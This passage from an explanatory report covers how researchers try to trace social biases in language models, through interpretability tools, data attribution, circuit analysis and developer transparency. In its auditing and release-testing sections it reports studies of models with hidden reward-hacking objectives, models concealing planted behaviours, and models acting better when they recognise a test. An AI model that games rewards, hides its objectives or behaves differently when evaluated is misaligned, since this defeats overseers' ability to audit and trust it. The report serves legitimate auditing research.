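Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three concepts, with medicine as the direction (1, 0), sport as (0, 1) and women's names as (0.6, 0.8). On some text, the activations are 1.2 and 1.6. The autoencoder can rebuild them exactly from 1.2 units of medicine and 1.6 of sport, or from 2 units of women's names. The penalty is $2.8\lambda$ for the first option and $2\lambda$ for the second, so training favours women's names. That is correct if the text contains a woman's name but wrong if it is about sports medicine. The activations are the same either way, so the method depends on assuming that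 few concepts are active at once.

Autoencoders also rebuild a model's activations imperfectly. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Most papers reported the damage on a linear scale, which made it look smaller, because the same rise in loss is much worse for a strong model than for a weak one. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that this was probably true, but that converting a loss into computing power is difficult.

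### How an attribution graph works

A sparse autoencoder shows which concepts are active at one point in a model, but not how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, addressed this by training a related network called a cross-layer transcoder. It predicts the output of the model's blocks of neurons instead of copying activations, so its features can replace those neurons to form a "replacement model" with more readable parts.

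For a single prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph of the replacement model. The nodes are mostly active features, and an arrow from feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is its effect on $t$ per unit of activation. If a feature for Dallas has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 towards a feature for Texas, it adds 3 to that feature's input.

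The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, as well as a more direct one. A graph describes the replacement model, so its paths are only hypotheses about the real one. To test the path through Texas, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in Claude itself and activated features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento".

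### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues measured how often a replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model. For a small 18-layer model, the best result was 50%. They tested only prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure leaves out the easiest predictions.

To study a single prompt, researchers add corrections for whatever the features fail to reproduce. The output then matches the model's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. The full graph may have millions of arrows, so the researchers also prune it. Their usual settings remove about nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the explained behaviour, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain.

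The method also takes the model's attention as given, so a graph can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. When the model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appeared to have almost no influence, but the researchers suspect that it acted mainly through attention. The same gap could hide a hiring bias. If an applicant's name changed which parts of the résumé the model attended to, the graph might attribute a low score to those parts and show no influence from the name.

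Lindsey and colleagues roughly judge that, with all these losses, they got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even in those they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. There is no agreed way to measure the share of the model's computation that the method explains, and neither the 50% nor the quarter is that share.

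The method does better on speed. Once someone has trained the transcoder, which is expensive, an experienced reader can sometimes spot the key mechanisms in a graph within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours. Checking that picture takes longer. Reading graphs for both résumés in all 10,000 pairs of the invented hiring case would take 20,000 to 40,000 hours, at one to two hours per graph. Reading them for fifty pairs in which the decisions differed would take 100 to 200 hours, and if a quarter of those 100 graphs made sense, the developer would have about 25 to learn from. That much work is practical for a serious complaint, but not for routine checks of every model and every kind of applicant.

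### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. In a passage quoted in *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, he called people's lack of understanding of AI "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

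Google DeepMind's interpretability team had become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, the main interpretability tool. In March 2025 it reported negative results for them on practical tasks. The team compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The probe did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI, and would measure its progress with experiments.

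In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that nobody should expect to compress a large model, which may take up a terabyte, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A large network, like the weather, may have high-level patterns that can't be described simply in terms of its parts. They recommended studying those patterns, such as directions in the activations, instead of building up from the smallest components.

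Lindsey and colleagues' own experience partly supports this. Their most consistent finding was the "massive complexity" behind even simple answers, which only an overwhelmingly large graph could describe faithfully. But they defend working from the bottom up because it can reveal mechanisms that nobody would have thought to test. A linear probe can test with little effort for a bias that someone already suspects, such as a racial bias, but it might never occur to anyone to test for a preference for applicants who mention chess.

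Tracing a bias also requires much less than describing the whole network. Karvonen and Marks nearly removed racial and gender gaps in models' hiring decisions by editing a few directions inside the models, without understanding most of the rest. The compression argument is therefore a stronger objection to guaranteeing that a model has no hidden biases than to explaining one known bias.

Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction to DeepMind. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long aimed mainly to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Another was a growing need to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour,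 including attacks by AI systems on real computers. Anthropic no longer treats a full account of the network as its main route to Amodei's goal, but it has not given up the goal itself, since researchers can detect a problem without such an account.

### The return to individual neurons

While the two teams were narrowing their aims, other researchers began to argue that networks had been readable all along. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's own neurons form as sparse a set of building blocks as the features of sparse autoencoders. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons, which avoids training a second network and the errors it introduces.

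In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. When Cammarata retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

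Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as neurons that start with one concept and extend to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

Cammarata acknowledges that the number of neurons with one job depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations an auditor includes. These choices are especially important for bias. Cammarata gives the example of a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If a neuron for nursing also responded weakly to women's names, an auditor using the same method might count that response as an offshoot of the neuron's one job, even though it would be a stereotype. A neuron that is easy to understand can therefore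 still contribute to a bias.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, tests whether weak activations matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many blocks of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those blocks to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The model can therefore predict ordinary text fairly well without most of these activations, but a hiring bias of a few percentage points might not survive the same cut. If the bias disappeared, its cause would be among the activations that this approach discards. As Bushnaq warned, a small rise in loss can also conceal a larger drop in ability in a strong model.

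*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic, examines how neurons affect a model's output instead of what activates them. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. Judged by its inputs, the neuron mixes unrelated topics, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

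They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact. If social biases work the same way, a developer could interpret the neurons involved in a bias but would have to find and change many of them.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) questions how far Goodfire's results extend and asks which texts the researchers used, because people need interpretability most when a model meets something unfamiliar. The post proposes tests on nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Ordinary résumés would be a fairly easy case by this standard, unlike résumés written to manipulate the model.

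### Harder parts, or only more of them?

If neurons in a large model are as easy to read as those in a small one, larger models mainly take more work to interpret. Cammarata's evidence suggests they are. Across versions of the image model that differed in size by a factor of 300, neurons remained readable and became more specific. For example, a small network has one neuron for cars, while a larger one has neurons for many kinds of car. Cammarata reports similar results for language models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

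Another reply to Goodfire, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), shows how quickly the work grows. It measures how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. As models grew, the number of neurons rose, but their share of the total fell, from 37.9% to 21.5% in Google's Gemma 3 family. The table covers the four families that use all their neurons for every token.

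| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 100× | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 23× | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 7× | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 4× | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

In every family, the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model. That is mildly encouraging, but an explanation must also cover how the neurons affect one another, and 20 times as many neurons form about 400 times as many possible pairs. Most pairs probably do not matter, but researchers still have to identify the ones that do.

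Another argument in the reply is that Goodfire's headline figure depends on what the researchers counted. Tigges and colleagues did not apply the cut to one block of neurons, which is active for every token. When that block is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the figure to 12%. The post measures only how many neurons a model needs, not how readable they are. Its writers plan to test Cammarata's 90% figure separately.

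The optimists and the sceptics may both be right, because a network can be too large to describe briefly even if each of its parts has a short, faithful description. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons. If someone could describe each one perfectly in 15 words, the descriptions would total about 20 million words, or roughly 200 long books, and would still leave out how the neurons interact.

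According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers the blocks of neurons already fairly tractable but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and for the activations that pass between layers.

### Searching for a planted bias

A practical test of interpretability is whether people can find a problem that someone else has hidden in a model. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model on invented documents about supposed biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of those biases. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents. Four teams then looked for the hidden objective without knowing what it was.

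Three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. This is good evidence for the value of access, but not for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams had both the parameters and the training data. The training data also contained documents that described the biases in plain words, and a developer looking for the source of a real stereotype is unlikely to find such a document.

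Lindsey and colleagues examined a model with the same kind of hidden goal. They expected the features for reward-model biases to be active only when those biases were relevant, but the features were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, which a search of the data would not have revealed. Fine-tuning had apparently tied the goal to the assistant's overall character. The researchers suggest that auditors could look for other ingrained habits by listing the features that are always active in such conversations. This might work for a general habit such as flattery, but it would miss a bias that appears only in response to certain names.

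A single model is a small sample, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides 56, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, that it does not disclose when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools, and the researchers compare the tools by how often the agent succeeds. Some interpretability tools helped, but the agent did best with tools that used other models to generate varied prompts, without examining the network's internals. Some tools that worked well on their own helped the agent little. Behaviours planted through documents, as in the chocolate experiment, were easier to find than those planted through example conversations, so such audits are probably harder than the three teams' success suggests.

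Neurons may do better when an auditor has an earlier copy of the model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base model, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They tested several kinds of planted behaviour, including ones transmitted by subliminal learning. The comparison is particularly useful there because lists of numbers that make a model love owls look harmless to a reader, but the changed neurons may still reveal what the model learned. In detecting harmful text, neurons usually beat keyword searches but did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as sparse autoencoders had done worse than linear probes at DeepMind.

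A developer can also train a model to describe what it has learned. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced "introspection adapters", which train a language model to report behaviours it picked up during fine-tuning. Like the training methods that reward models for naming what influenced an answer, these adapters give the auditor a statement to check but do not trace the underlying mechanism.

All of these tests have an answer, and the auditors know that there is something to find. With a real model, they may find nothing and have to decide what that means. Suppose that one model in five has a certain kind of hidden bias, and that an audit detects it a quarter of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability that the model has the bias is

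$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.75}{0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8} \approx 0.16$$

The audit has lowered the probability only from 20% to 16%. If it detected 90% of such biases, a clean result would lower the probability to about 2%. Lindsey and colleagues similarly think that finding no problem using attribution graphs should change anyone's mind only slightly, because the method could easily miss one.

### Agents that do interpretability, and checks before release

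Examining the 1.3 million neurons in the largest Gemma 3 model by hand, at ten minutes each, would take one person more than 100 working years. Tigges and colleagues therefore had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then asked another model to predict from a description when the neuron would be strongly active. It could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.

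Random text is an easy comparison. The description "medicine" would pick out most passages for a neuron that responds only to nurses, even though the difference could be crucial in a study of gender. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate the neuron's strong activations word by word. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the simulated activations, they undid 73% of the damage that their method could have repaired. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is the best evidence that the descriptions capture a cause of the activations, because the agents had to use them to produce something new.

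Automation of this kind is the main reason to think that interpretability could keep up with larger models. Computers take over work that once required more human labour for every added neuron, and the agents improve as models do. But the results of *AuditBench* suggest that an agent may still fail to work out what is wrong with a model even when the network is readable. The agents' descriptions also have to be checked, often by another model with its own blind spots.

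Developers already use interpretability when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Nanda opens the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised that it was being tested, so it might have behaved worse in real use. Anthropic's researchers found internal representations linked to this recognition, suppressed them and ran the tests again. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which the original tests alone could not have shown.

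A similar check would be useful for social bias. The models that Karvonen and Marks studied seemed fair only in simple tests, possibly because they recognised a familiar kind of fairness test. Suppressing that recognition and running the paired résumés again would show whether it affected the results.

Interpretability methods now have to work on larger networks and also do some of the monitoring that people used to do by reading a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

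## Are some biases untraceable in principle?

Faster computers could score more training documents, and AI agents could describe more neurons, but neither would help if a bias had no single source. There are some mathematical reasons to think this happens. Two causes may each be enough to produce a bias, several accounts of a mechanism may fit a network equally well, and some searches would take longer than any realistic computer could run. Researchers can often get around these problems by asking a slightly different question.

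### When either of two documents is enough

Suppose that a model's training data include documents A and B, and that either one is enough to teach the model a preference for applicants from a certain university. Nothing else in the data teaches this preference. A developer retrains the model in every possible way and measures the bias:

| Document A | Document B | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Included | Included | 10 points |
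| Included | Removed | 10 points |
| Removed | Included | 10 points |
| Removed | Removed | 0 points |

Removing only A or only B changes nothing, so leave-one-out retraining gives both documents zero credit. Removing both eliminates the bias. More computing power would not reveal which document was the real cause, because the table already covers every case.

Shapley values, which divide a score among a model's inputs, can also divide a bias among documents. If A is added first, it adds ten points and B adds nothing. If B is added first, the reverse happens, so averaging the two orders gives each document five points. This is a reasonable way to share the credit, but it doesn't predict the effect of a deletion, because removing A alone still leaves the bias unchanged.

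Real training data contain many near-copies of the same text, which can make the effect of one copy a poor guide to the effect of all of them. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked out the difference for linear regression, which fits a straight line or its equivalent to data. Suppose that an example appears $c$ times and that each copy has leverage $h$, meaning that the fitted value at that point rises by $h$ when that copy's own value rises by 1. Removing all the copies then changes a prediction by

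$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. With two copies and a leverage of 0.4, the ratio is 6. Anyone who added up the separate effects of the two copies would expect a ratio of 2.

### Groups of examples

Documents can instead be removed in groups, but somebody has to choose the groups. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), testing each of $n$ examples separately takes $n + 1$ training runs. The number of possible groups is $2^n$, which doubles with every extra example. With 300 examples, there are about $2 \times 10^{90}$ groups, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A set of 200,000 preference pairs contains about 20 billion groups of two and 1.3 quadrillion groups of three.

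Hu and colleagues studied shortcuts for finding the most influential group of examples. The usual one scores every example separately and takes those with the highest scores, which they proved can fail even in linear regression. A better method removes the top example, scores the rest again and repeats, which captures some of the interactions between examples. But it would not favor removing either document A or document B first, because both start with a score of zero.

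Estimating the effect of a group that someone has already chosen is much easier. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) built 1,700 groups of training examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. They put similar examples together to make the estimates as inaccurate as possible, then compared the sum of each group's influence scores with the actual effect of removing the group, measured by retraining without it. The sums usually understated the effect but ranked the groups almost correctly, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. An auditor could therefore use them to decide which of several websites to investigate first. However, the models were simple classifiers, and Koh and colleagues showed mathematically that the pattern need not hold in general.

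*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction for how each pair of examples in a group acts together. In tests on six combinations of datasets and models, where the largest model was a small image network, the corrected scores matched the results of retraining substantially better than simply adding up the individual scores did. But a correction for pairs doesn't capture every kind of redundancy. For example, if any one of ten documents is enough to produce a bias, the bias remains after nine of them are removed.

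*Shapley values for cluster importance* (2020) instead proposes fixing a few groups of training data in advance and dividing the credit among them. Ten groups have 1,024 combinations, which a developer could test on small models, ideally with several random seeds for each. But if two websites carry the same articles, removing either one may change nothing, and the original problem returns. Putting near-copies in the same group would solve this for repeated articles, but not for a stereotype that thousands of writers have expressed in different words.

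### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Redundancy inside a network causes a similar problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example with one input, $X$, which is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The example becomes a hiring bias if $X$ is 1 for names from one ethnic group and an output of 1 means rejection.

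Researchers often test a proposed circuit by switching off everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Suppose a network contains two circuits, A and B, that are equally small and do exactly the same thing. Each passes the test alone, and they also pass together. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't determine whether to choose A or B.

The researcher can settle the question with a different experiment, which sets A to 1 for an applicant with $X = 0$. The network now rejects the applicant. If B were the whole mechanism, changing A would have made no difference. The same experiment on B rules out A as the whole mechanism, which leaves only the circuit with both parts. In this case, the explanations fit the evidence equally well because the researcher had not tried enough interventions. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish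 the explanations.

If an edit shrinks a gap in interview rates, that effect is real even if other parts of the network could also have produced the gap. But there may be no unique answer to whether the edited part is *the* place where the bias happens.

Even a tiny network can have many explanations. An example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six parts:

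$$x_2,\quad x_1,\quad x_1,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad x_1 \oplus x_2,\quad 0$$

The symbol $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of two values is 1. The network combines all six parts with $\oplus$, and the result always equals $x_2$. Of the 64 possible subsets of the parts, or circuits, 16 give the correct output for every input. Five of those 16 contain no smaller circuit that works. One consists of the first part alone, which suggests that the network copies $x_2$. The other four each pair a copy of $x_1$ with a copy of $x_1 \oplus x_2$, which suggests that the network works out $x_2$ from two other quantities.

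*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts a 2025 study in which Méloux and colleagues listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. They used two strategies. One was to find a circuit and then interpret it, and the other was to propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Neither led to a unique answer. Several circuits reproduced the output without error, a single circuit had several interpretations, and several algorithms matched the same network. The number of explanations rose steeply with the size of the network.

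These networks were small enough to search completely, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also found competing circuits in Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour about equally well. Suppose a model rejects an applicant when the total from its connections exceeds 5, and four connections contribute 4, 3, 3 and 2. The 4 and the 2 add up to 6, and so do the two 3s, so either pair is enough for a rejection even though they share no connection. A large network has so many possible combinations that such coincidences are bound to occur.

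Alternative circuits may be rarer for some decisions than for others. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, a study from November 2026, tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If hiring models behave the same way, the mechanism will be hardest to identify for borderline applicants, whose results a small bias is most likely to change.

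Researchers disagree about how much this multiplicity matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares it to biology, where different structures can perform the same function. On that view, two circuits for a bias may be two descriptions of one process, and an auditor could use either. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits produced by different defensible analyses were not interchangeable in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may handle different examples of one task with different mechanisms. Two circuits for a hiring bias could then both be right, each for different applicants.

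### Explanations that work on random networks

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and ran a standard analysis, which reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared to respond by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has a similar problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random and which have therefore learned nothing.

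The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on randomised copies of the network. If $k$ of $B$ random copies do at least as well as the trained network, the probability of such a good result by chance is estimated as

$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

If three of 100 random copies match the trained network, $p$ is about 0.04. If none match, 20 copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test can take fairly little compute.

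The researchers tried this on BERT, an early language model, using probes that predicted whether a film review was positive. Probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the 100 random copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies. Random layers preserve much of the information about the words they receive, and a probe can use it. A probe that detects gender in a hiring model might likewise just be detecting the applicant's name.

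This test detects explanations that would fit almost any network, but it can't distinguish between several that fit the trained one. In the example with A and B, both one-part circuits could easily pass the comparison with random networks. The paper therefore recommends reporting all the remaining explanations instead of picking one.

### Searches that would take too long

Even if a network has a single smallest circuit for a bias, finding it may be infeasible. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of simple neurons. One problem they studied was finding a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the whole network for a given input.

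A researcher can easily check a proposed circuit by running it, but trying every possible circuit would take far too long. A network with 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets of neurons, and at a billion checks per second, testing them all would take about 40 trillion years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more neurons in the same time.

A cleverer method might avoid most of those checks, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network would also solve thousands of other hard problems, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. The problem stays hard even for networks with only a few layers, and no efficient method can guarantee a circuit close to the smallest size. Finding a circuit that works for every possible input is harder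 still, because even checking one may require testing all the inputs. Counting the circuits that work is also intractable, so a researcher may not be able to learn how many rival explanations exist.

Methods that remove one part at a time are fast, but they can stop at a larger circuit than necessary. In the six-part network, the first three parts, $x_2$, $x_1$ and $x_1$, together give the correct output. Removing any one of them breaks the circuit, so such a method stops there. Removing both copies of $x_1$ at once would have left a smaller circuit that works.

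These are worst-case results, like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about Shapley values. They rule out an efficient method that succeeds on every network, including networks designed to be difficult. They do not show that any particular trained model is difficult. Programmers routinely solve large practical cases of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that some circuit problems could be translated into a form that existing software handles well. Trained networks may also have a structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests otherwise.

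A less demanding goal is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one neuron it cannot do without, and Adolfi and colleagues describe an efficient way to do this. The researcher puts the neurons in a fixed order. Keeping all of them works and keeping none fails, so at some point in the order, removing one more neuron breaks the behaviour. In a network with a million neurons, the researcher can find such a point in about 20 checks by repeatedly halving the range. The resulting circuit may still include many unnecessary neurons.

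Some questions about redundancy are manageable too. To learn whether any combination drawn from 20 suspect neurons is necessary for a biased decision, a researcher has to test about a million combinations, however large the rest of the network is.

Hadad and colleagues went further and used verification software to prove that their circuits would keep matching the whole network under any small change to an image. A standard method that only tested sample images found circuits of about the same size, but only 10% to 47% of them had this property, depending on the dataset. The proofs took 3 to 50 minutes per circuit, while the standard method took less than a second. A related guarantee, covering changes to the activations outside the circuit, took up to 90 minutes. The networks were small image classifiers, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for leading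 models.

### Three meanings of "untraceable"

A developer who calls a bias untraceable may mean that it has no unique source, as with documents A and B. Either document was enough to produce the bias, so no future method could give a more accurate answer by naming just one. The developer can still eliminate the bias by deleting both.

The developer may instead mean that a source exists but costs too much to find. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues warn in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) that researchers who cannot afford to retrain a large model can get the wrong answer from substitutes, such as smaller models or fine-tuning in place of pretraining. For example, fine-tuning experiments tend to exaggerate how much private text a model will reveal, because they repeat the same text several times while pretraining usually shows it once. Cheaper computing would make more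 of the proper experiments possible, but it would help much less with a search that doubles in length with every added document or neuron.

Many stereotypes probably come from a broad statistical pattern in the training data, such as millions of sentences that pair nurses with "she", and are untraceable in the sense that no smaller part of the data is responsible. The pattern can still be a cause, and a developer could test this by changing the pronouns in a large random share of those sentences, retraining the model with several random seeds and measuring the stereotype again. If the stereotype weakened, the developer would have traced it to the overall association between nurses and women in the data, though not to any document or author.

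## What can outsiders see, and what does the law let them demand?

Changing the pronouns in millions of sentences and retraining the model requires the training data, which only the developer has for most leading models. A rejected applicant, a journalist or a court may have only the model's answers, so how far they can trace a bias depends on what the developer publishes and what the law can make it hand over.

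### How much developers publish about their data

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score was 40.69. Twelve of the questions ask how the company acquired its training data, including its main licensed and synthetic sources. Another five ask about the data's size, languages and subject matter, whether any outside party has direct access to it, and whether outsiders could reproduce it from the description. These are the scores for ten of the companies:

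| Company | Model | Acquisition of data | Properties of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 58% | 40% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 0% | 0% |
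| Average of all 13 | | 31% | 15% |

Anyone can download the models from Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, but all these companies disclosed about the training data was its size, which is almost no help in tracing a bias.

The average score across all 100 questions fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Part of that fall comes from changes to the index, because Wan and colleagues kept only nine questions unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute in 2024 and withheld it in 2025.

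Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. But IBM answered every question about its data, so disclosure is at least possible for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

Secrecy about which other models a company used to build its own also matters, because a model can pick up a preference from text that a related model wrote. Only seven of the 13 companies disclosed which models theirs depended on, such as a teacher model used in distillation. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of 95 publications, that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources.

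The index covers only companies, so it leaves out the Allen Institute for AI and its fully open Olmo models. In 2025 the institute also released OLMoTrace, a tool that finds long passages in a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data, usually within seconds. The tool is good for checking whether a model is repeating its training data. It is much less useful for bias, because a matching passage need not have caused the answer, and a hiring model's one-word "no" would match a huge number of documents. The open data have been more valuable than the tool. Yahia and colleagues used them to compare stereotypes with word patterns in the models' training text, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for GPT-5.5.

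### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and colleagues, distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the parameters and activations. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about how the developer made the model, such as its training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

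An auditor with black-box access can run a paired-input test, which can establish that a bias exists and measure its size. The result applies to the service as it was that day, since a company can replace the model or change its hidden instructions without telling anyone. Karvonen and Marks found that realistic details in the prompt can bring out a bias, so an auditor who tests only the bare model may learn little about the hiring software an employer has built on it.

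An auditor who has the parameters can keep a fixed copy of the model and find out which activations affect the bias, but not how the model learned it. To find out when the bias appeared, the auditor would also need checkpoints saved during training.

An auditor who has the data but not the model can count how often "nurse" appears near "she" but cannot show that the model learned anything from that pattern. Hohensinner and colleagues point out that linking parts of a network to their sources in the data requires full disclosure of both. Removing suspect documents and retraining the model also requires the training code and a lot of computing power. To trace a bias that comes from a reward, the auditor would need records of how the reward scored the model's answers, like those OpenAI used to trace the goblins.

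Outsiders can examine all this without developers publishing it. Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors deeper access through a restricted interface or on secure premises, with a legal duty of confidentiality. That would protect commercial secrets, but unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides who gets access and what they may examine.

### The European right to an explanation

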